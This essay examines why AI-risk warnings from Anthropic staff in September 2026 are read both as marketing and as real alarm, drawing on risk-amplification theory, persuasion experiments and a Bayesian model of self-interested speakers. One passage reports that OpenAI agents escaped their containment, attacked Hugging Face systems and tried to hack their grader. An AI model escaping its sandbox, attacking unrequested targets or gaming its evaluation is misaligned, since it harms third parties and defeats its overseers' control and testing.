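# Why warnings about AI risk are read both as hype and as catastrophe

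## What happened in September 2026, and the two ways it was read

Warnings about AI risk are public statements that artificial intelligence could do grave harm, in the extreme case by killing everyone. Academics and campaigners make them, and so do the people who build the technology. The builders' warnings are hard to judge because the builders see systems that nobody outside has seen, but also stand to gain if the public thinks those systems are immensely powerful. Some listeners read these warnings as hype, meant to sell the technology, raise money or win favourable rules. Others read them as true reports of a possible catastrophe. Many people seem to both fear the technology and distrust the speaker, and it is not obvious how the two attitudes fit together.

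Between 8 and 12 September 2026, three people from Anthropic, including one who was leaving the company, issued alignment warnings, which are public statements that AI systems may pursue ends their makers did not intend and cause serious harm as a result. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, one of the few firms, including OpenAI and Google, that compete to train the most capable AI models. Much of the worry inside these firms concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the ends its makers intend. Developers train a model on examples and rewards, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and then test what it does. A model can pass these tests even if it has learnt something other than what they wanted. In a weak system that is a nuisance. The larger fear is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because people might then be unable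 to correct the mistake.

### A resignation, a number and an essay

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he left over recursive self-improvement, in which AI automatically improves its own capabilities. Coxon accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the ...". He added, "This is not a marketing stunt", evidently to keep readers from dismissing his warning as hype.

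He had some grounds for doing so. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and he told Axios that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, so leaving reduced his financial interest in the industry but didn't eliminate it.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and was staying in the job, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put his personal estimate of the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate was about systems that had not been built, and he rated the risk from existing models as low. GDN Online pointed out that he did not explain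 how such future systems would kill everyone.

Among AI researchers, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People outside the field take the number as a literal risk, and hardly any of them would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it now helps to build its own successors. The other was an incident at OpenAI.

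That incident involved agents, which Newport describes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* as a simple loop. An ordinary computer program gives a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, updates the description and starts again. Newport offers this as a corrective to extinction talk, which he finds deranged. During the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked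 computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His remedy has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, with more time for safety work and for outsiders to check it.

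### Why a company warns about its own product

Amodei's explanation starts from a dilemma. If careful people refuse to build AI, humanity loses the cures and growth it could bring, or authoritarian powers get it first, but building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and push its rivals to compete on safety. It counts informing the public about the dangers as part of that work. Amodei acknowledges that this leads people to accuse the company of hype and of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to favour the firms they should restrain.

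Competition gives the companies' staff another reason to speak out. A firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so employees who want a slower pace have to ask someone outside to impose it on every firm. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for throttling development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down by itself. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose testimony to Canadian parliamentarians appears on openparliament.ca, made the same argument from outside the companies. He acknowledged that their leaders may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but said they are a few years from building something that scares them and want somebody to defuse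 the race.

Neither explanation rules out a commercial motive, and the timing invited suspicion because in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, marketing for the sale was likely to start in mid-October at the earliest, and the company could be valued at $2 trillion.

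### The same statements, read twice

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent read Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay all as hype. He wrote on 15 September that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that its name is "existential risk". He said the week's events were no surprise to anyone who had watched the company since 2021, and called them "the product". To Trent, the word "frontier" in Amodei's title sounded like statesmanship but served to keep competitors out.

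Axios' editors had reached the opposite conclusion on 9 September, when only the resignation and the replies to it were public. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they reported the critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were talking up their products to raise their valuations and attract rules that would suit them. They set the charge aside because they had spent months speaking with dozens of people inside these companies, who sounded more and more frightened and had seen models that the public had not. The editors wrote that "it seems reckless not to take them seriously".

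Both arguments are weaker than they look. Trent relies on timing and on the fact that Anthropic has talked this way since its founding. But people who founded a company because they were afraid of AI would also have talked this way from the start, so the pattern fits sincerity about as well as cynicism. Axios relies on what staff say in private. Those remarks are decent evidence that the fear is real, though a conversation with a journalist is never wholly private. They are much weaker evidence that the fear is correct, as the editors conceded when they called the warnings impossible to validate.

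### The claims inside a warning

Part of the trouble is that believing a company's warning about AI means accepting at least four separate claims: that the technology is powerful, that it is dangerous, that the speaker is sincere, and that the world needs a certain remedy. Coxon's post makes the first claim by predicting systems that can "hack anything", the second by talking of everyone dying, and the third by denying that it is a marketing stunt. It says so little about a remedy that Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had left out the essential part, what anyone should do. Amodei proposed a remedy four days later.

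These claims are only loosely connected. AI has to be powerful to be dangerous in the way Coxon describes, so anyone who accepts the danger has to accept the power. But someone can accept the power without accepting the danger, and that leaves room for a sales pitch. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, summarises the charge, which he rejects: an AI clever enough to kill all humans must be clever enough for your business. Sincerity is independent of both danger and power, since an honest person can be wrong about a danger and a salesman can exploit a real one. Much of the September episode was about sincerity alone. Coxon reported what the builders of AI believe, and Hubinger confirmed that they believe it. A listener who is fully convinced by both learns that the builders are afraid, but still has to decide how much the builders know.

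Some listeners accepted parts of the warnings and rejected others. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and that Amodei means what he says. He rejected the remedy, arguing that every part of it benefits Anthropic and that monitoring fails unless a government compels it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and prominent industry critic, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He also doubted the motive. In June he had described the two companies' talk of slowing down as "pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the danger as a "doom loop" and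 trusted the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with government to contain any harm. His department also had its own interests, since it was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time.

The British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence without first settling who was honest. In a letter that AJ Bell quotes, he wrote that opinion ranged from warnings about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" ahead of a share sale, and added, "Either way, governments must now step in."

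### What "at once" can mean

To say that the public hears hype and catastrophe at once is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters because the possible meanings have different causes.

The audience may simply be divided between the two readings, as Trent and the editors of Axios were. Karpf thought no neutral reading of Amodei's essay was possible, because people who already see Amodei as the good man of AI will find responsible leadership in it, and those who see him as a huckster will find more hucksterism. If Karpf is right, the essay does little to change anyone's mind, and what people already thought of the speaker must explain how they read it.

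A single listener may also fear the danger and doubt the person announcing it. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, came close to this in a radio interview. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), she was "shocked" by the posts and thought some of it could be "PR and marketing", then pleaded with investors to stay away from a company with such values. Karpf's view is mixed in a different way, since he believes what Amodei says but would not give him the job of managing the hazard. Doubting a speaker's honesty is different from doubting their fitness to manage the hazard, and survey questions about "trust" alone don't separate the two. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei attributes the public's dim view of AI to "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in which people suspect that companies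 and governments are always devising some new way to cheat them. If he is right, fear and distrust are hardly in tension, because people who expect the worst of an industry may well fear what it builds.

The remaining possibility is that one public shifts over time from the hype reading to the catastrophe reading, or back again. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four comparable warnings between 2023 and Coxon's. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the argument had barely changed, but that public opinion had turned against AI data centres early in 2026. That explanation is plausible, but views are a poor measure of belief because a post reaches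 people who scorn it as well as people it frightens. The drop in views from Leike's post to Sharma's also does not look like a public steadily coming to accept the warnings.

The following sections test each of these meanings against a different kind of evidence. Counting how many people hold each view is enough to study a divided audience, but it doesn't show how many people hold both views at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a population fear AI and 60% distrust the companies that warn about it. The two groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the population must be in both, but as many as 60% could be. Only a survey in which the same people answer both questions can narrow that range. Studying change over time requires either repeated answers to the same question or an older alarm about another technology whose outcome is already known.

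## The theory of how public alarm about a risk grows or fades

Public concern about a hazard often has little to do with the harm that specialists expect from it. Radiation from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania will probably kill nobody, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Radon gas in homes is a well-documented danger, and most people ignore it. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to describe both outcomes with one framework. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, where a transmitter strengthens some signals and weakens others as it passes them on. A risk signal is any message or event from which people draw conclusions about a danger. As it passes through media, institutions and groups, public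 concern can grow (social amplification) or shrink (attenuation). If the framework is right, the same warning about AI could frighten one group and leave another unmoved.

### From an event to its consequences

The sequence starts with an event or a report, such as an accident, the discovery of a leak or a study of people's exposure to air pollutants. People then infer something larger from it, and Kasperson and colleagues list several examples. News that industrial chemicals are depleting the ozone layer suggests that a new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared. When regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience, people infer that the managers are concealing the risk and cannot be trusted. Pollution spreading beyond a waste site suggests that nobody is in control, and a dispute among scientists suggests that the experts do not understand the hazard. Reassurance can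 also backfire, because regulators who call a contaminant in the water a very low risk compared with others may seem not to care about the people it will harm.

The list is nearly forty years old, but it fits September 2026 rather well. Coxon resigned on grounds of conscience, the escape of OpenAI's agents resembled the spreading pollution, and Marcus and Hubinger supplied the dispute among experts. The resignation and the escape both give people reason to fear AI and to doubt those in charge of it, so public fear of the technology and distrust of its makers are roughly what one would expect. The hype reading is harder to explain with the list, because someone who takes a warning as advertising has dismissed the signal altogether.

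Signals about a risk pass through what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations. These include the scientists who assess the risk, the bodies that manage it, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, public agencies, and friends and coworkers. Each station takes in only part of what reaches it, interprets that part, and sends on a new message suited to its own role and audience. The signal can therefore change both when a station receives it and when the station passes it on. Sometimes interpretation alone changes the signal, as when people outside the field take Hubinger's 10% literally.

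The filtering can begin before the public hears anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain, when the public was intensely worried about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. So journalists, politicians and the public heard about cancer from tainted food and water but not about exposure through the air.

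Four features of the information about a risk affect whether public alarm grows or fades. Heavy coverage can raise concern whether or not it is accurate, because it keeps attention on one danger and reminds people of earlier failures. Dispute among experts makes people wonder whether anyone understands the hazard, and tends to increase concern if they already fear it. Dramatisation makes a danger easier to imagine, as when reports during the Three Mile Island accident warned that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. Symbols bring associations that the speaker may not intend, as when talk of nuclear energy makes people think of mushroom clouds.

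People interpret information about a risk using mental shortcuts and their own values, and compare their impressions with those of people around them. They then decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it or whoever manages it. If a political group takes up the issue, its members may become fixed in their views and resist new information. A place or technology can also acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it without considering the details.

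These responses have further consequences, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Sales fall, governments write rules, insurers charge more, and protests may follow. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French rivals celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. An AI company that expects to profit from a rival's accident could likewise find that demand falls for its own products.

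Distrust of one technology can also spread to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes workshops in which members of the British public discussed ways to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants kept bringing up fracking, a disputed way of extracting gas, and complained "but they told us it was safe". This made them doubt assurances about the new methods. The public response can even change the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest phases of operation.

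### How concern fades

Attenuation works through the same stations. Some attenuation is indispensable, because people have to ignore most risks to get through a day, but it becomes dangerous when it hides a serious hazard. The 1988 examples include radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, potent carcinogens found in peanut butter. Familiarity helps to explain some of these cases. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone believes they understand trains. Direct experience can alarm people, but it can also reassure them, as when most of their car journeys end safely.

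Concern may also stay low while the evidence mounts. A 2022 paper by Kasperson and colleagues introduces work by Cantor and colleagues, who used the framework to study the opioid crisis in the United States. They found that the public response stayed muted before 2011 even as warning signs increased, which allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency. The 2022 paper also describes work by Schweizer and colleagues on systemic risks, which spread through connected systems. People tend to underrate such risks because the risks seem distant, cause and effect are ambiguous, and the public does not trust the scientific assessments. All three reasons could apply to AI. Much of the feared harm lies in the future, no one has established how today's models would lead to extinction, and many of the assessments come from companies that sell AI.

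Alarm can also fade as media coverage declines. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* cites research in which concern about genetically modified food appeared to fade as reporting declined, but people's view of its benefits remained less favorable for at least a year. A warning about AI could therefore still affect people's views after coverage and concern have died down.

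### Dread, the unknown and where AI falls

The framework describes how signals move, but it also needs to explain why some hazards disturb people more than others. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 1988 paper, had offered an explanation in *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987. When people rate many hazards on many qualities, most of the differences fall along two dimensions. The first is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. Nuclear accidents rank high on dread, for example, and food additives rank low. The second is how unknown a hazard is, which is high when the danger is new, hard to observe, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science.

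Extinction by AI, as Coxon and Hubinger describe it, belongs near the top of both of Slovic's dimensions. Everyone would die, including people who never chose to take part, and the central fear is that humans could no longer correct the system. The technology is also new, the harm has not happened, and specialists disagree about whether it ever could. This placement is an inference from the content of the warnings and is not based on ratings of AI.

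A chatbot that helps with homework sits far from a feared future AI on Slovic's map of perceived risks. People use it voluntarily, many know it well, and they can close the window if it makes a mistake. Because "AI" covers at least two points on the map, familiarity with the everyday product may do little to reduce fear of the future one. It may also encourage people to read warnings as hype. To someone who knows AI as a fallible assistant, a sales campaign is a fairly natural explanation for claims that it could end humanity.

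The dimensions matter for policy because people want stricter regulation of high-dread hazards than of low-dread hazards with the same death toll, according to earlier research summarized in *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018). The dimensions also help explain why small accidents can have large effects. A minor failure in an unfamiliar system can cause great concern if people take it as evidence that the risk is poorly understood or badly managed, and that worse will follow. Amodei drew that inference from the incident with OpenAI's agents, although the incident did little damage.

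### One warning along two routes

Coxon's post can illustrate how amplification and attenuation happen together. Amplification began when Hubinger confirmed the post from inside Anthropic, since people tend to believe a factual statement more when a different source repeats it. The editors of Axios then vouched that the fear inside the companies was real, and their readers came to see one employee's reason for leaving as a danger to take seriously.

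On the other route, Trent connected the post with Anthropic's business and passed it on as marketing. Trent's readers still heard about extinction, so the subject reached more people, but Trent made the danger seem smaller. Wider reach can therefore come with less concern. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European Food Safety Authority report, likewise cites an argument by Wardman and Löfstedt that wider spread on social media need not mean greater amplification of risk.

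One person can react in both ways, as Wendy Hall did. Such a mixed reaction is easier to understand if listeners judge the speaker along with the message. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that receivers perceive the source and the signal as a unit, and that a press release from the nuclear industry is less credible to them than a statement from an independent scientist. They gave no example of an industry warning about itself, so evidence of how self-interest affects such a warning must come from research on trust in sources.

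Early work on the framework dealt almost entirely with harm, but Ram and Webler, whose study of offshore wind power is described in the 2022 paper, pointed out that public discussion can increase or reduce perceived benefits as well as perceived risks. A warning's claim that AI is powerful can therefore spread among investors while its claim that AI is dangerous fades, whether or not the speaker meant to sell anything.

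### What happened when researchers tested it

Renn, Burns and colleagues compared the framework with a database of 128 hazard events, most of them from roughly the preceding ten years. *Social amplification of risk*, an early report on those events, examined how physical damage, press coverage and public perception contributed to social and economic effects. It concluded that social processes substantially shaped the size and kind of those effects, in ways that varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard. However, a comparison of past events cannot easily separate causes, because press coverage may create public concern or follow from it. The main AI warning also differs from all 128 cases in that it concerns an event that has not happened.

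Experiments with transmission chains come closer to showing the process itself. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass on information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent they knew essentially nothing about. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of the chemical, then discussed it freely with a second person. The second talked to a third, and so on, for up to ten people.

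In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 separate items, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains' messages also became less alike. On average, 53% of the items in one chain's message were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. One chain ended up talking about breastfeeding, and another about Greenpeace protests.

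On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted, about 24% of the negative statements remained by the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. The message as a whole was getting shorter, so amplification here means that a growing share of it was negative, not that people said more and more alarming things. Speakers who ended up seeing triclosan as more dangerous tended to drop more of the reassuring statements, though the correlation was modest, at 0.25.

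Listeners moved towards the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues represented this with a simple rule, in which perceived risk and the message's negative share both run from 0 to 1:

new view = old view + *s* × (negative share of the message − old view)

The factor *s* measures social influence and is about 0.45 in the data. Someone who starts at 0.40 and hears a message that is 80% negative moves to 0.58. The measurement behind the rule is weak because participants did not know triclosan, so their "old view" was really their view of chemicals in food and cosmetics. The rule also leaves out a drop of 0.14 that the line fitted to the data includes for people whose message matched that view exactly.

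The study's finding that passing on a message can push a group towards an extreme comes from computer simulations that used this rule. Each simulated person also altered the message at random, with a bias towards their own view. When everyone in a chain began worried, a neutral message became alarming, and when everyone began unworried, it became reassuring. Even in a neutral group, a neutral message could become either by chance. In the real chains, people held a mixture of views and their judgements varied considerably. The simulations therefore offer a possible explanation for how separate communities could turn the same AI warning into an alarming message in one and a reassuring message in another, but nobody observed that division in the laboratory.

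Jagiello and Hills asked whether dread speeds up the process. They recruited 154 people for 14 chains, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives, and had them write messages instead of talking. Each chain began with articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. In the messages, 74% of statements about nuclear energy and 65% of those about additives were negative. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains but did not rise significantly along the additive chains.

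Jagiello and Hills concluded that messages about dreaded topics turn negative faster. Their direct test does not support this, because the difference between the two topics in how fast negativity rose was far from significant (p = 0.62). Perceived risk also rose equally for both topics, by an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The safer conclusion is that people wrote more negatively about the dreaded topic throughout. If the same holds for AI, people would retell an extinction warning more gloomily than a warning about faulty software, but readers' own views would not necessarily shift further.

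The experiment also tested a correction by splitting each chain into two branches at the sixth position. On one branch, the sixth person read the original balanced articles as well as the latest message. The distortion rate was 20% on that branch and 61% on the other, but the correction did not detectably reduce the share of negative statements in the nuclear chains. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives some reason to doubt that recirculating the full text of an AI warning would reverse the change in tone caused by retelling. People who knew more about the subject beforehand passed on fewer negative statements and changed their views less.

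Neither experiment included a speaker who stood to gain. The coders sorted statements by whether they made the chemical or the power source look dangerous or safe, so they would probably have counted a remark such as "they only say that to sell it" as neutral. The chains are therefore some evidence of how alarm spreads, but very little evidence of how suspicion of the person raising it spreads.

### Objections to the framework

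Calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply that somebody knows its actual size. Rayner (1988), in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, objected that the framework favours the experts' supposedly objective account and treats the public's as a distortion of it. The paper that proposed the framework had explicitly denied that there is a true risk and a distorted one. But this does not fully answer Rayner, because the paper's central question was why risks that experts consider minor provoke major concern, and that question depends on using the experts' assessment as a baseline.

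Sceptical Scot's *It was like the Titanic* (2019) asks whether amplification makes a risk "louder or riskier". It can do either, as the reactor restarts showed, and the two are easily confused for AI. Public alarm might lead to a slowdown that makes AI safer, or it might convince governments that the technology is decisive and make them race harder to develop it.

For radon, researchers can count cancers and compare the number with public concern. There is no such count for extinction by AI, and specialists' estimates range from Hubinger's figure to Marcus's view that no realistic scenario exists, so nobody can show that public alarm or calm about AI is out of proportion. Researchers can still measure whether concern rises or falls as a message passes from one audience to the next. Busby and Duckett, whose proposal the 2022 paper reports, would also study how people who disagree about a risk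 explain one another's reactions. This approach suits the AI dispute because each side has a theory of what is wrong with the other.

The framework is also better at organizing past events than at predicting new ones. The 1988 paper that introduced it called it "fledgling" and left its predictive power to be tested over time. For example, dispute about a hazard may raise concern by suggesting that nobody understands it, or lower concern by giving people an excuse to ignore it. Because the framework can explain either result after the fact, it is hard to prove wrong.

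In 2022 Roger Kasperson, a member of the original team, replied with Webler and two others who had not been on it, after reviewing more than 50 articles published since 2003. They largely accepted the point, conceding that the framework helps organise evidence and generate hypotheses but is not a predictive theory of social outcomes. This is a reasonable defence of the framework as a checklist, but it offers little to someone who needs to know how people will react to the next AI warning.

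The original framework also predates social media. In 1988 most sources reached the public through newspapers and broadcasters, whereas Coxon could reach it directly. Kasperson and colleagues argued that the basic idea still holds, because platforms and influencers can be treated as further stations. But they also saw real changes in that algorithms select what people see, platforms profit from moral outrage, and users attach their own interests to debates about risk to promote themselves. In one study they cite, social media amplified a risk for some audiences while attenuating it for others. In another, Twitter users who worried about misinformation were less inclined to share information about risks, which suggests that suspicion can slow the spread of a warning as well as change its meaning. They admitted that researchers knew much more about what spreads than about why it spreads or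 how it affects decisions.

For AI, a more serious gap in the framework may be its treatment of economic incentives. Cantor and colleagues found that it gave them too little weight in the opioid crisis, and suggested that economic theory deals with them better. The hype reading is a claim about economic incentives. Researchers can use the framework to trace how that claim passes from one station to the next, but not to determine whether it is true.

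## How people judge a speaker who has something to gain

Someone who hears an AI company warn about AI usually can't check the danger, but can ask how likely the company would be to give the same warning if there were no danger. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, uses that likelihood to show how much the speaker's motive should matter. Few people do this calculation in their heads, but it provides a standard to compare with the experiments.

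### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and then hears a warning from a speaker who has nothing to gain. This speaker has an 80% chance of warning if the danger is real, and a 20% chance of warning by mistake if it is not. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 are real, and the speaker warns about 80 of them. The speaker also warns about 180 of the 900 that are not real. So 80 of the 260 warnings are true, and a listener who hears one should now think the danger has about a 31% chance of being real.

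An interested source is a speaker who stands to gain if the audience believes the message, and who therefore has a reason to warn whether or not the danger is real. If such a speaker warns in 60% of the 900 harmless cases, there are 540 false warnings beside the 80 true ones, and a warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of real danger to only about 13%. A different speaker might have a lot to lose from a false warning, perhaps a career. If that speaker warns in only 5% of the harmless cases, there are 45 false warnings, and the same warning raises the listener's estimate to 64%.

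| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains from being believed | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| Loses by a false warning | 80% | 5% | 64% |

The general formula is:

belief after the warning = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is how likely the listener thought the danger was before hearing the warning, *a* is the chance of a warning if the danger is real, and *b* is the chance of a warning if it is not.

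Even the interested speaker's warning raises the listener's belief in danger a little. If *a* and *b* are equal, the warning gives no evidence either way and the listener stays at 10%. Belief falls below 10% only if the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. A listener might think so if, for instance, they suppose that a company facing a real danger would keep quiet about it while a company with a harmless product would boast, but that belief needs its own support. Doubting the motive is, by itself, a reason to ignore the warning but not evidence of safety, so someone who reads Amodei's essay as marketing has no reason to think AI safer than they did the day before. If their original 10% came from earlier company warnings that they now also consider marketing, they should go back to whatever they believed before hearing them.

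### Believing the warning and trusting those in charge

Two kinds of trust affect how a listener responds to a warning. Trust in the message is how far the listener treats a speaker's statement as evidence that it is true. Trust in the manager is how far the listener expects those in charge of a hazard to keep it under control. If expected harm is the listener's belief in the danger multiplied by the chance that control fails, more trust in the message can raise it, while more trust in the manager can lower it.

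A trusting listener thinks the warning is disinterested, so gives it a 31% chance of being true, and gives those in charge a 20% chance of failing. Expected harm is 0.31 × 0.2, or about 0.06. A distrustful listener thinks the warning is self-interested, so gives it a 13% chance of being true, but gives the same people an 80% chance of failing. Expected harm is then 0.13 × 0.8, or about 0.10, so the distrustful listener expects more harm despite believing the warning less.

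This result depends on the numbers. With beliefs of 31% and 13%, the distrustful listener expects more harm only if they put the chance of failure above about 48%. Still, the example may help explain why, as Kasperson and colleagues note, distrust in experts can either heighten or reduce people's sense of risk. Distrust should reduce it when experts warn of a danger and heighten it when they are supposed to contain one, and AI companies have both roles.

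The model treats the two judgements as separate, but an alignment warning is also a claim about control. A listener who believes Hubinger that Anthropic still lacks a plan for superintelligence can hardly keep putting the managers' chance of failing at 20%. If that figure rises to 50%, the trusting listener's expected harm rises to about 0.15 and exceeds the distrustful listener's. The model also leaves out the technology's benefits and assumes that every failure is equally severe. It assumes that listeners know how often each speaker would raise a false alarm, although that is much of what they disagree about.

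Three independent warnings from interested speakers would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 21%. But Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei came from the same company and presumably drew on much of the same evidence, so their three warnings should raise it by less.

Some survey results fit the distinction between the two kinds of trust. *Relationships among Trust in Messages, Risk Perception, and Risk Reduction Preferences*, a survey on avian influenza in Taiwan, found that people who trusted the information more also saw more risk, with a correlation of 0.31. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) *Perception of strong social norms during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey of about 1,150 people, found that those who trusted authoritative organisations more thought infection somewhat less likely (−0.19), while trust in other organisations had practically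 no relationship with perceived risk.

The Taiwanese measure of trust combined the credibility of the source with the quality of the argument, so the figure partly reflects whether people found the information convincing. According to the same paper, most studies had found a negative relationship between trust in messages and perceived risk, possibly because many official messages are reassuring and people who believe them worry less. For warnings, the relationship should be positive.

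### How closely trust and perceived risk go together

Siegrist (2021) concluded in a literature review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, that the importance of trust in explaining what people think about a hazard varies by hazard and by group of respondents. Most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and Siegrist called for experiments on whether trust is a consequence of people's attitudes.

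Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people to rate how risky 33 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, were for their country and how much confidence they had in the authorities regulating each one. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and paid online respondents in the United States. People with more confidence saw less risk, but the correlation was only −0.22. Squaring that figure suggests that trust accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in overall perceived risk. The correlation also varied considerably from one hazard to another.

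AI was not on the list. Social media, perhaps the closest item, had the third-lowest score for confidence in the authorities, 2.77 on a scale from 1 to 7. Its perceived risk was 4.39, above the average of 3.88 but well below the 6.02 for climate change. Participants felt they knew more about social media than about anything else on the list except smoking. So people can distrust the regulation of a technology they feel they know well without ranking it among the greatest risks.

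Trust should arguably matter more when a hazard is unfamiliar. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, use the example of deciding whether to go for a walk in April, when the weather is hard to predict. As uncertainty increases, people rely more on the judgement of others. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, went further and proposed that trust in the authorities determines perceived risk where people lack knowledge, but is unrelated to it where they have knowledge of their own. They examined this proposal with 91 participants. If this were right, trust ought to dominate public judgement of a future superintelligence, which nobody has encountered.

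Pauer and colleagues repeated the study closely and found the reverse. Trust predicted perceived risk slightly better for hazards that people felt they knew well. The standardised coefficient was −0.18 for hazards where a person's self-rated knowledge was well above their own average, and −0.15 where it was well below. This result undermines the idea that public ignorance about AI makes trust in the companies decisive.

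In the same data, trust was a slightly better predictor where people felt they had less control over a hazard than they would like, particularly for hazards they often encountered. Hardly anyone outside the frontier companies controls how fast AI develops, so trust may matter a little more for AI. But the researchers had not specified this analysis in detail beforehand, and the effect was again small.

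### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Experiments on persuasion deal more directly with the speaker's motive. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) presented people with a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement, and the criminal proved very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. Few audiences would ordinarily take a criminal's advice on the law, but self-interest cannot easily explain a criminal's call for stronger enforcement, because criminals have good reason to want it weak.

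Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied the inferences behind such reactions. Listeners often know about pressures that might push a speaker towards a certain position. If the speaker takes that position, the pressure is enough to explain the statement, and listeners discount it. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning gives the examples of a celebrity paid to endorse a product and an expert witness hired by the lawyers in a case. A speaker who goes against the pressure, for instance by defending an opinion to someone known to reject it, gives listeners a reason to think the belief is real.

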